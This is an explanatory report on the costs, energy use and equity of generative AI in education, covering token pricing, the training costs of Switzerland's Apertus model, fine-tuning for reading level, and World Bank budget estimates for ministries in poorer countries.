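# Generative AI in education: what it costs, what it consumes and who is left out

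## What it takes to put a generative model in front of a learner

In education, learners, teachers and school administrators use generative AI, which is software that composes new text, speech or images on request. Most of this software runs on a large language model, a program that extracts statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue whatever a person types. A pupil can ask it to explain fractions again in simpler words, and a teacher can ask for a lesson plan or for comments on an essay.

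Schools used AI before chatbots arrived. Adaptive-learning programs choose the next exercise from a pupil's earlier answers, and other systems flag pupils who seem likely to drop out. *Exploring AI's Disruptive Promise for Education Systems in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Srinivasan and Twinomugisha, 2025), a World Bank study of India and Nigeria, explains that those tools need structured data and separate preparation for each subject. A general chatbot needs almost no preparation, so teachers and students often started using one before any institution had made a decision about it. Governments are also interested, because an estimated 70 per cent of ten-year-olds in developing countries cannot read and understand a simple text, and trained teachers are scarce. But the study describes the research on generative tutors as young, with most of it coming from small pilots.

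A ministry or university considering a generative AI tool needs to know whether it can pay for the tool and power it for years, not just for a pilot, and which learners the tool would miss. The two answers depend on each other, because the learners who are cheapest to serve are usually those who already have a device, a network connection and electricity.

### One question, there and back

A learner needs a device to use a chatbot, and someone has to buy it, charge it and replace it when the battery fades. Where pupils must bring their own device, the family pays. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) puts the price of a typical smartphone at about 60 per cent of a month's income in low-income countries, compared with about 4 per cent in high-income ones. Taxes account for some of that price. When Kenya removed its 16 per cent value added tax on handsets, purchases rose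 by more than 200 per cent.

The question then travels from the tablet to a router or phone mast, and onward by cable or satellite. A line of text uses very little data, though speech and pictures use much more, and a school on a monthly contract pays whether or not anyone uses the connection. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, reports that a basic mobile data package costs a median of 1.2 per cent of national income per head worldwide. In the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest economies, the median is 6.1 per cent, three times the usual affordability target of 2 per cent. Fixed broadband costs even more. According to the World Bank, even a limited subscription takes 29 per cent of average monthly income in low-income countries.

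The learner's question goes to a data centre, a building full of computers, quite possibly on another continent, since data centres cluster in rich countries. Software there splits the question into tokens, the units of text that a model processes and produces and that providers charge for. A token is often a word or part of one, and "Why does ice float?" comes to about five. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Engineers call this computation inference.

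A learner's question is usually a small part of the text the model processes. The software typically sends it with standing instructions (to act as a patient science tutor, say) and the whole conversation so far, so the tenth question in a session involves far more tokens than the first. The same sentence can also take more tokens in Hausa or Khmer than in English, and the ratio between the two counts is called the language premium. If the premium is two, a provider that charges by the token charges about twice as much for the same lesson.

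A model must be trained before release. Training is the computation that sets the model's parameters, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it produces. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters each time to reduce the error. The developer pays for training once for each version of the model, however many pupils use it, while the cost of inference recurs with every question. A school that rents access therefore pays for inference directly and for training only through whatever share the provider builds into the price.

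Renting a model can itself be difficult. The World Bank notes that firms in developing countries may struggle to obtain foreign currency or use credit cards when they buy tokens from providers abroad. School districts would probably find this no easier.

The answer comes back by the same route, and then somebody has to judge whether it is right. A fluent explanation of why ice floats can be wrong, and a pupil who needed to ask probably doesn't know enough to notice. The costs should therefore include the teacher's time and training in where such tools fail.

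A school can run a generative model on its own devices instead of connecting to a remote one. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them on suitable hardware, and a small language model is light enough for a laptop or a phone. An AI tutor that uses a small open-weight model can therefore work offline, and Srinivasan and Twinomugisha recommend small and offline models where infrastructure is weak. The school then pays no network or token charges for lessons, but it has to own and maintain a better machine, and the model is usually less capable than the largest ones.

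### Adding up the bill

Total cost of ownership is everything a school system pays for a tool over its life: devices, power, connectivity, staff training, support and usage charges. Part of this is fixed cost, which stays the same however many learners use the tool. Marginal cost is what one more learner adds to the total.

In an invented example, a school spends $6,000 a year on tablets, a connection and teacher training, and the provider charges $2 a year per pupil. The average cost is $62 per pupil with 100 pupils and $22 with 300. The marginal cost is $2 until the tablets run out at 300 pupils. Pilot organisers who report only the $2 are correct, but a ministry cannot build a budget on that figure. A free chatbot removes the $2 charge but not the $6,000. Where providers charge by usage, the bill rises as pupils use the tool more, which is hard to fit into a budget fixed a year ahead.

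A fixed cost can be small per learner when many learners share it. In Malawi, the National Language Data Trust signed 15 agreements with media houses and government agencies to gather material in Chichewa, a language with little usable digital data. According to the World Bank, the stock of high-quality audio grew from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at a preliminary estimate of under $10 an hour. No single school could justify that expense, but it is very small when divided among all the Chichewa-speaking pupils who might one day talk to an AI tutor.

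### Adding up the electricity

A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy a 1,000-watt appliance uses in one hour. A laptop drawing 30 watts uses 0.03 kWh in the same time. Data centres use energy for cooling and converting power as well as for computing. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, overhead uses another 0.2 kWh for every kilowatt-hour the computers use. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, and it varies by grid and by hour.

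One multiplication turns energy into emissions. With round numbers chosen for illustration:

1,000 kWh of computing × PUE of 1.2 × 0.4 kg of CO₂ equivalent per kWh = 480 kg of CO₂ equivalent

On a cleaner grid, at 0.05 kg per kWh, the same computing emits 60 kg. If the energy of one prompt has been measured, multiplying it by the number of prompts gives the first term. The formula covers only the data centre and leaves out the tablet and the router, which draw on the school's own supply, possibly a diesel generator.

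The World Bank warns that a data centre that joins a congested or fossil-fuelled grid may raise emissions and local electricity prices. The households paying those prices may live far from the pupils using the model. For many schools, though, a reliable supply matters more than how much electricity the model uses. About three-quarters of firms in sub-Saharan Africa report power outages, which will also interrupt lessons in schools on the same grid.

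### Whom a tool can miss

A learner can lose out in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy. One is the access gap, the difference between learners who can reach a tool and those who can't. A pupil whose school has no electricity cannot use a chatbot there, however good or cheap it is.

ITU estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and that 2 billion do not. The share is 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones, and 82 per cent in urban areas and 63 per cent in rural ones. Young people are more likely than older people to be online, with 86 per cent of those aged 15 to 24 using the internet. Lack of coverage explains little of the gap in use. About 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G signal, so at least 1.7 billion of the 2 billion people offline have coverage. Many have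 no device. In low-income countries, only 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind.

Schools are less likely than people to have internet access. More than a fifth of primary schools worldwide have no electricity, and fewer than half have internet access for teaching, according to UNESCO Institute for Statistics figures in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). In the least developed countries, more than half of schools have no electricity, and around three-quarters lack computers and internet.

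The World Bank's press release for its report, reprinted by Premier Media as *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), reports that nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. The electricity figure is milder than UNESCO's and hard to reconcile with it, since many of the least developed countries are African and rural schools should fare worse than average. UNESCO's figure is safer for planning because it comes from a standing international indicator, while the release gives no definition or source for its own.

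Governments intend to connect more schools. If every country met its own target, 85 per cent of primary schools would be online by 2030, up from under half in 2024, according to the World Education Blog's *Benchmarking transforms a global goal into tangible national commitments* (2026). That would still leave out about one primary school in seven, and it would not help the 273 million children and young people who are not in school.

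The use gap is the difference in who uses the tools they have access to, and with what guidance. The best current comparison between countries is Microsoft's September 2026 report, which covers 147 economies (MediaPost, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls*, 2026). It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use a generative AI product. The world figure was 18.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8 per cent in the first, with Singapore at 64.3 per cent and Thailand at 13.4 per cent, according to the Thai news service InfoQuest (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives averages of 28.8 per cent for the Global North and 16.2 per cent for the Global South, and reports that the gap between them is growing.

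These figures cover working-age people, so they are only a rough guide to classroom use, and they do not separate people who cannot reach the tools from people who do not want them. Still, lack of access is clearly not the only reason people don't use them. In the United States, where nearly everyone who wants a connection can get one, the figure is 33.0 per cent.

The pattern is less predictable among teachers. The World Bank's report gives survey figures showing that, as of 2024, 51 per cent of teachers in lower-middle-income countries had used AI in their teaching over the previous year, compared with 39 per cent in high-income countries. Only five lower-middle-income countries and no low-income ones took part, so the ranking may not hold more widely. In the lower-middle-income group, 77 per cent of teachers reported a need for training in the use of AI, while 43 per cent had received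 some. Two classes can have identical tablets even though only one of their teachers has been shown how to check the chatbot's answers.

The outcome gap is the difference in who learns or otherwise benefits from a tool once people are using it. The clearest example comes from Kenya, where researchers gave small business owners an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It raised the performance of businesses that were already doing well and lowered that of firms without the practices needed to use its advice. A tutor can instead help weaker students more. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha report that in a trial with 1,035 students in Ghana, an AI mathematics tutor called Rori had particularly strong effects on pupils who had started behind their grade level. An average gain is compatible with either pattern, so it matters whether researchers publish separate results for weak and strong pupils.

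### How trials measure learning

Every test has its own scale, so researchers report gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's scores are. If pupils average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, a programme that lifts the average to 52.6 has an effect of 0.26 SD, the same as the average effect in the Ghanaian trial after six months. Where scores follow a bell curve, that effect would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. AI-assisted essay marking in 178 Brazilian public schools had an effect of 0.09 SD, enough to move the same pupil to about the 54th percentile.

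Some researchers convert such gains into equivalent years of schooling, the amount of ordinary schooling that would produce the same gain in that setting. The conversion needs care because a moderate gain becomes an impressive number of years where ordinary progress is slow. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha put the gain from a six-week pilot in Nigeria at about 0.3 SD and equate it with nearly two years of typical learning, which implies that a typical year there adds only about 0.15 SD. The same gain would convert into fewer years in a system where pupils normally learn faster.

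The reported effect also depends on whose scores are averaged. An intent-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to a programme, whether or not they used it. If half the pupils never log in and gain nothing, while the rest gain 0.2 SD, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.1 SD. A company selling a tutor may prefer to quote the 0.2. That figure may overstate the tutor's effect, because keen pupils are the most likely to log in and might have improved anyway. The intent-to-treat effect is also more relevant to a ministry, which pays for the whole class.

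## Building a model for teaching: Switzerland's Apertus and cheaper routes

A government that wants its own language model, rather than renting one, has to pay to train it, and Switzerland has published an unusually full account of what that takes. In September 2025 two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a large language model that anyone can download, inspect and change. Apertus is a general model, not a tutor. A ministry that wanted a tutor could adapt Apertus, train a similar model from scratch, or write instructions for a commercial model without training anything.

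### What the Swiss team built

*Apertus*, the project's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes two versions of the model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 per cent of it in languages other than English. A shorter second stage, which included material in 149 languages, trained the models to answer questions and follow instructions.

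There is little text in most of the 1,811 languages. In the web collection that supplied most of the non-English material, Russian and Mandarin each account for about 13 per cent of documents and Hindi for 0.45 per cent. All the languages outside the 40 largest together make up 2.4 per cent. In 20 languages with plentiful text, such as Russian and German, the team kept only the best 10 or 33 per cent of documents. It sampled the other languages at random, and a language with few web pages can contribute little.

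Developers of open-weight models seldom publish their training data. The Swiss team released its data-preparation scripts, code and intermediate versions of the model, so outsiders can check what it was trained on. The team also excluded websites whose owners block AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages), including copies of those sites collected as far back as 2013. This reduced the English educational text from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens and the multilingual collection from 47 to 45 trillion. A ministry worried about copyright might readily accept that loss.

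The technical report lists 102 people, but not how long each of them worked: 17 in the core team, 70 contributors, 12 advisers and 3 leaders. Some of the work was research, but much of it was keeping thousands of processors running. Slow file storage, a faulty driver and operating-system crashes interrupted training, and the machine typically ran for only a few hours between failures. The team also tried using less precise arithmetic to train the smaller model. Training ran 26 per cent faster, but after 300 billion tokens the model's errors had grown so much that the team went back to the old method. A country whose engineers have never trained such a model should budget for failed runs as well as the successful one.

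### From parameters and tokens to a bill

A rule of thumb gives the amount of computing from two numbers:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

An operation is one addition or multiplication. To predict a token, the software multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. For the larger Apertus model:

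6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted in more detail and got 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7 per cent more. Most of the difference comes from relating each token to the ones before it, a computation the rule leaves out.

A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing, and a GPU-hour is one such chip working for an hour. The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours. This is close to the total calculated from the run's speed. At full scale, each GPU processed 723 tokens a second, so 15 trillion tokens needed about 5.8 million GPU-hours. With 4,096 GPUs, that would take 59 days without interruption. The team considers 90 days, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, realistic.

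The technical report gives no price, because CSCS granted the project time on Alps, its own supercomputer. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU per hour, the main run would cost $12 million, or $18 million over the realistic 90 days. Neither figure includes the smaller model, preliminary experiments, data preparation or salaries. If the 17 core members had each worked on it for a year at a cost of $150,000 per person, that would add $2.6 million.

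The team estimates that computing for the run used 5 gigawatt-hours (5 million kWh) of electricity, assuming that each processor module drew 560 watts for the 90 days. That is about as much as 1,100 homes use in a year, at 4,500 kWh each. CSCS runs on hydropower and cools its machines with water that it returns to Lake Lugano. The same run at a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, on a grid emitting 0.4 kg of CO₂ equivalent per kWh, would cause about 2,400 tonnes of emissions. At 10 cents per kWh, the electricity would cost $500,000, far less than renting the processors.

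### How far Apertus is from the largest models

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for its rules. A training run of that size requires about 15 times as much computing as the larger Apertus model. At the same speed and price, it would take 89 million GPU-hours and cost $178 million. With the same allowance for interruptions, it would cost about $260 million and take nearly 17 months on all 10,752 GPUs in CSCS's Alps, one of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers.

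Good commercial models can cost much less than that. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an Anthropic article quoted by the forum user backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that many "used considerably less". backslashN notes that the figure includes the later stages of training, and a reply points out that Anthropic's very largest models may still have used more. Earlier, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $2 per GPU-hour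 and the Swiss machine's speed, $30 million buys about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, between two and three times what Apertus used.

So the final training run explains only part of the gap between a public model and a commercial one. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, as 凤凰网 also reports. Companies find those algorithms by running many experiments, and they have far more hardware for this than public projects do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million high-end GPUs at the end of 2025. Even a tenth of that upper limit would be nearly 40 times the size of Alps.

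Better algorithms should eventually make training cheaper for public builders too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Its method places models evaluated on different tests on one scale of ability, and the *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* now uses the same approach. If that pace continued, in about 18 months a public team with Apertus's computing budget could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations.

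That is probably too hopeful. Companies keep many of their methods secret, and their models will have improved by then. Some methods also help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. A national project the size of Apertus could benefit from such a technique, but a university training a very small model would gain little.

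### Adapting a model that already exists

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples, so that its answers fit a particular style or subject. *Classroom AI* (Oh, Whang and colleagues, 2026) used it to make six versions of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each version answers questions for one level of learner, from children in the first two years of primary school to university students and other adults.

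The researchers first used AI to write many examples of the same question answered at different levels. Several language models produced about 550 questions in each of 54 subjects, close to 30,000 in all. An open-weight model then wrote 54 answers to each question, one for each combination of six audiences and nine limits on sentence length.

Software sorted the answers by difficulty using seven readability formulas, which estimate a school grade from features such as sentence length, syllables per word and lists of easy words. Because the formulas often disagree, the researchers put them into three groups with one vote each. Each answer was given the level that at least two groups chose, or the middle level if all three differed. If the model had written an answer for eight-year-olds but it scored as harder, it became training material for an older group.

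On average, the fine-tuned models hit the intended level 35.64 percentage points more often than the same model did with prompts alone. That is a large gain, but the researchers used similar formulas to select the training examples and mark the results. An eighth formula, which they had not used for sorting, gave similar results, but it also relies on the lengths of words and sentences, so it is not a very independent check. The fine-tuned models answered multiple-choice science questions about as accurately as the original.

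Human judgement gives better support. In surveys of 208 adults, participants ranked six answers to the same question from easiest to hardest. In the first survey, their order matched the intended one with a correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. But most of the participants were university students, and the researchers did not test the models with pupils. One participant remarked that young children would not understand a layer of computer networking however clearly the model explained it. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their method simplifies the wording but does not make the idea itself less difficult. The study is good evidence that fine-tuning can control reading level, but it does not show whether children learn more from the result.

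The computing for such a project costs very little. Suppose a ministry fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter Apertus on 100 million tokens, roughly a thousand books. The model's original training processed 6,960 tokens a second on each GPU. At that speed, one pass through the material would take about four GPU-hours and cost $8. Even if the ministry's training ran at a tenth of that speed and took 50 attempts, the computing would cost $4,000. The main expense is paying people to choose the material, check it against the curriculum and try the result with pupils.

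The choice of starting model affects who controls the adapted one. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI holds the adapted parameters and could stop offering them. A ministry that adapts an open-weight model keeps its own copy. The Swiss team has made this easier by publishing Swiss court decisions, parliamentary records and Romansh texts, left out of the original training, that others can use to customise the model. The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, has reported a fine-tuned version for in-house translation in Ticino, Switzerland's Italian-speaking canton. It has also released 16 smaller models, which are closer to running on the hardware an ordinary school owns.

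### Instructing a commercial model

The cheapest route is to leave the model's parameters unchanged and write standing instructions that describe the pupil's age, the subject and the kind of help to give. This avoids the cost of training, but the instructions add tokens to every question.

Oh and colleagues' comparison shows a weakness of this route. When asked to answer for third graders, the models they discuss tend to write above that level, and the youngest groups are the hardest to write for. The researchers suggest this is because easy explanations are rarer in the text models learn from. However, GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models probably follow such instructions better, so the gap of nearly 36 points may overstate what a school would gain from fine-tuning now.

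A school could also borrow half of the researchers' method. They used prompts to generate training examples, then readability formulas to sort good attempts from bad ones. Simple software could run the same check on each answer before a pupil sees it and have the model rewrite it if the reading level is too high. This would add some delay and use more tokens, but a single programmer could probably build it.

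### Who can afford which route

All the GPU costs below assume $2 an hour and cover one successful run, without salaries or interruptions.

| Route | GPU-hours before the first lesson | Cost | Who could plausibly take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations | 89 million | $178 million | Large AI companies, or several rich states together |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model like Apertus | 6 million | $12 million | Rich countries with a national supercomputer, or groups of countries |
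| Train an 8-billion-parameter model on the same text | 0.6 million | $1.2 million | Countries with a strong research university and access to a large machine |
| Fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model | 4 | $8 | University departments, publishers, ministries with a few engineers |
| Write prompts for a commercial model | 0 | $0 | Any school that can already pay for access |

The main obstacle to the second and third routes is probably a shortage of specialists and computing power rather than money. Many middle-income countries could find $12 million, which is $12 per pupil in a system with a million pupils. They would find it much harder to bring together dozens of specialists and several thousand GPUs for three months, and to do so again when the model is out of date. Switzerland already had the specialists and the GPUs. Countries that share languages or institutions can share the burden,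 as the builders of EuroLLM, a model for European languages, have done.

Training a model from scratch would be a poor use of a low-income country's education budget, since a fine-tuned open model would nearly always give pupils something better for less money. Such a country is short of good text in local languages. A collection like Malawi's Chichewa recordings stays useful when a better model is released, because engineers can use it to adapt that model too.

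### The argument over public models

Supporters of public models want control over the tools that schools depend on. A commercial provider can change or withdraw a model mid-year. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT with almost no warning, then restored it for paying users after complaints. A school system with its own copy of Apertus can keep the same version until its teachers are ready to change. The school system can also examine the training data if the model gives pupils a slanted account of history.

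Language is the other main argument. Commercial developers have little reason to work on Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which only tens of thousands of people speak. The Apertus team made Romansh training material, and according to *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 report on the news site persoenlich.com, the model has since become much better at translating into Romansh. The Romansh language organisation of the same name says its own translation system contributed to the improvement. A public builder can also reduce the language premium for a small language by choosing how the software divides it into tokens.

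Critics reply that a public model is of little use if pupils and teachers prefer something else. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads and some real uses, but also weaknesses on important tasks that keep the model from competing well. The Swiss AI Initiative describes Apertus as competitive with the best open models of the same size. That comparison is a fair test of the engineering, but pupils will compare Apertus with the free chatbot on their phones, which is usually stronger. The first version could read only text, so a pupil could not show it a photograph of a geometry problem. Version 1.5 added images and sound in July 2026 (Swiss IT Magazine, *Apertus 1.5*), long after commercial chatbots had both.

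Commercial companies also learn from the huge numbers of people who use their products. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, will give the Apertus researchers feedback that users of its assistant, Lumo, choose to share. Teachers could provide similar feedback on classroom use. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list studies with professionals and the public as future work, and they advise against deploying Apertus without extensive further adaptation and testing for the intended purpose. For a tool that children will use, that work could easily cost more than the fine-tuning.

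These objections are strong reasons not to train a national model for schools alone. The case for a national model is stronger where courts, hospitals, researchers and public offices would also use it, because schools then pay only for adapting it.

Somebody must also run the model. At two bytes per parameter, the larger Apertus model takes up 140 gigabytes, too much for one typical data-centre GPU, so the host needs at least two. Renting two around the clock, including during school holidays, costs about $35,000 a year at $2 an hour each, and a busy school system would need many more. Public AI, a nonprofit service, offers Apertus to people who can't host it themselves. Its partners include Amazon's cloud business and Intel, so a school that uses it may still depend on American companies for computing. Swiss schools have a domestic alternative in Swisscom, the national telecoms company and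 a project partner, but many poorer countries have no comparable host.

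## What a ministry would pay: the World Bank's costing for poorer countries

Most ministries will rent a model rather than train or host one, so their bill will depend on how much teachers and pupils use it. The World Bank examined these costs in a 2026 working paper, *Costing AI Use in Education in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*.

### From buying to paying by use

The World Bank's *Budgeting for AI in education*, a September 2026 article about the paper, divides spending on education technology into three overlapping periods. At first, ministries bought computers and permanent software licences, which risked being out of date within a few years. Later they subscribed to online platforms or leased equipment for a flat fee, and risked paying for things nobody used. With generative AI, they pay for computing as people use it, and risk an unpredictable bill.

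Flat fees can waste a lot of money. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Implementation is Essential Education Infrastructure* gives an estimate that 65 per cent of education software licences go unused. At that rate, $10 licences cost nearly $29 per person who uses one. A ministry that pays by the token is not charged for pupils who never log in.

An AI tutor usually carries all three risks at once, through its tablets, its internet connection and its tokens.

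### A token budget for a million pupils

Suppose a million pupils each have 100 sessions a year with an AI tutor, or about three a week in a 35-week school year. In each session the pupil asks ten questions of 50 tokens and receives ten answers of 200 tokens. The software adds 1,000 tokens of standing instructions to every request. The yearly charge is then:

pupils × sessions per pupil × tokens per session × price per token

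Providers set one price for input, the text a model processes, and a higher one for output, the text it produces. Output is easy to count: ten answers make 2,000 tokens. Input is much larger, because the software sends the whole conversation again with every question. The first request is 1,050 tokens long, the second 1,300 and the tenth 3,300. For a session of n exchanges:

input tokens = 1,000n + 50 × n(n + 1)/2 + 200 × n(n − 1)/2

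The first term covers the standing instructions. The second covers the pupil's questions. The software sends the first question n times, the next one n − 1 times and the last one once, for a total of n(n + 1)/2. The third covers the earlier answers in the same way. In a long session, the second and third terms are each roughly n²/2 times the length of a question or answer, so a conversation twice as long involves about four times as much re-sent text. Ten exchanges need 21,750 input tokens, of which the pupil typed 500.

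Two Google models show the range of prices. In August 2026, Google listed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model, at $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Gemini 4 Carbon, a frontier model (one of the most capable on sale), at $4 for input and $20 for output from 1 December 2026.

| Exchanges in the session | Input tokens | Output tokens | Flash-Lite | Carbon | Carbon with caching |
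|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,750 | 1,000 | 0.5 cents | 5.1 cents | 2.9 cents |
| 10 | 21,750 | 2,000 | 1.2 cents | 12.7 cents | 5.7 cents |
| 20 | 68,500 | 4,000 | 3.1 cents | 35.4 cents | 11.6 cents |
| 40 | 237,000 | 8,000 | 9.1 cents | 110.8 cents | 24.8 cents |

For 100 million ten-exchange sessions a year, the ministry would pay $1.15 million with Flash-Lite ($1.15 per pupil) and $12.7 million with Carbon ($12.70 per pupil). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 would cost twice as much as Carbon, based on the prices of $8 and $40 reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

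The last column covers caching, a discount on repeated text. The provider stores its processed copy of the conversation so far and charges less when the next request opens with the same words. For Carbon, Google Cloud charges 20 cents per million cached tokens instead of $4. In a ten-exchange session, 18,450 of the 21,750 input tokens are repeats, so the national bill falls from $12.7 million to $5.7 million. The repeated text still grows with the square of the number of exchanges, but it is cheap enough that a session's total cost rises roughly in line with its length.

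The saving is smaller with Flash-Lite, because output makes up more of the bill and Google charges $1 per million tokens for each hour of storage. If sessions last half an hour, storage costs about $110,000 a year and the total falls from $1.15 million to about $0.76 million. Developers can also lose the discount by accident if they put the time of day at the top of the instructions, because no two requests then open with the same words. Caches also expire. Anthropic offers five-minute and one-hour versions, according to Franzen, so a pupil's first question after break may be charged at full price.

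Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Google charges for that text as output. This could cost far more than caching saves. If the model reasons for 500 tokens before each answer, the bill without caching rises to $2.4 million with Flash-Lite and $22.7 million with Carbon. A ministry should therefore measure in a pilot how many tokens the model uses for reasoning, and limit reasoning for simple questions if the provider allows it.

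Speech is the other one, and young children who cannot yet read need it. Google lists an effective price of about 3.7 cents a minute for one of its audio models. Ten minutes of speech in each session would cost $37 million a year, nearly three times the whole text bill for the frontier model. The tablet's own software could read written answers aloud for much less, where it has a voice for the pupil's language.

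### Why the same lesson costs more in some languages

All of these figures assume lessons in English. The software that divides text into tokens, called a tokenizer, has a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by starting with very small pieces of text and repeatedly joining the pair that occurs most often in a large sample. The sample typically contains a lot of English, so common English words become single tokens. A Telugu or Hausa word may appear so rarely that it stays split into several tokens.

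Scripts and grammar add to the difference. Many tokenizers start from bytes, the basic units of computer storage. An English letter takes one byte and a character in the Hindi or Amharic script takes three, so a rare character can use up three tokens by itself. Languages such as Swahili and Tamil also express in one word what takes several in English. *Ninakupenda* is Swahili for "I love you", and each of the many combinations of subject, tense and object is rarer in the sample than the separate English words.

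When OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages, using both the old tokenizer and the new one. Dividing each count by the English count gives the language premium.

| Language | Tokens, old | Tokens, new | Premium, old | Premium, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
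| Urdu | 82 | 33 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Tamil | 116 | 35 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

One greeting is a tiny sample, and OpenAI chose the languages to show off the improvement. None of the 20 is native to sub-Saharan Africa, so African languages may have gained less. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov and colleagues, 2023), a broader comparison, found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Newer tokenizers have probably narrowed that range.

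If pupils wrote in Hindi at a premium of 1.3 and the standing instructions stayed in English, the yearly bill without caching would rise from $1.15 million to $1.4 million with Flash-Lite and from $12.7 million to $15.3 million with Carbon. At the old premium of 3.3, it would be $3.1 million with Flash-Lite and $32.7 million with Carbon. Google uses its own tokenizers, so its premiums will differ from OpenAI's. A ministry can measure them cheaply before it signs a contract by running a few hundred pages of textbook, in English and in translation, through each provider's token counter.

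Offering several languages costs more than the premium alone, because somebody also has to test the answers in each language. VOCTECH, a vocational training centre in Southeast Asia, wanted a chatbot with multilingual support for students who struggle with English. EdTech Hub, a research organisation, advised the centre to choose its most valuable uses first, because several features raise the price that chatbot vendors charge.

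### The rest of the bill

Tokens are the new item in a ministry's budget, but pupils also need devices. The unit costs in this example are assumptions for a low-income country, and real costs vary widely. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Digital Learning Cost Calculator* lets ministries make their own preliminary estimates, though it does not replace formal procurement.

Ten pupils share each tablet, so the country needs 100,000 tablets. Each costs $150 and lasts three years. There are 2,500 schools, and each pays $100 a month for a connection. Half of the schools have no electricity and need solar equipment, which costs $1,000 a year per school, including replacement batteries. The others spend a total of $100,000 on charging. Training and support cost $100 a year for each of the 25,000 teachers, one for every 40 pupils.

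A ministry could instead give the tool only to teachers. Suppose each teacher has 200 planning sessions a year, one for each working day. A session has five exchanges, with questions of 200 tokens and answers of 1,000, because a lesson plan is longer than an explanation of fractions. Each session uses 18,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, more than a pupil's session, but there are 5 million sessions instead of 100 million. Every teacher gets a tablet, $5 of mobile data a month and $10 a year for charging.

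| Yearly cost in millions of dollars, without caching | Pupils, Flash-Lite | Pupils, Carbon | Teachers only, Flash-Lite | Teachers only, Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.15 | 12.70 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Devices | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Connectivity | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Power | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Training and support | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Total | 13.00 | 24.55 | 5.59 | 6.36 |

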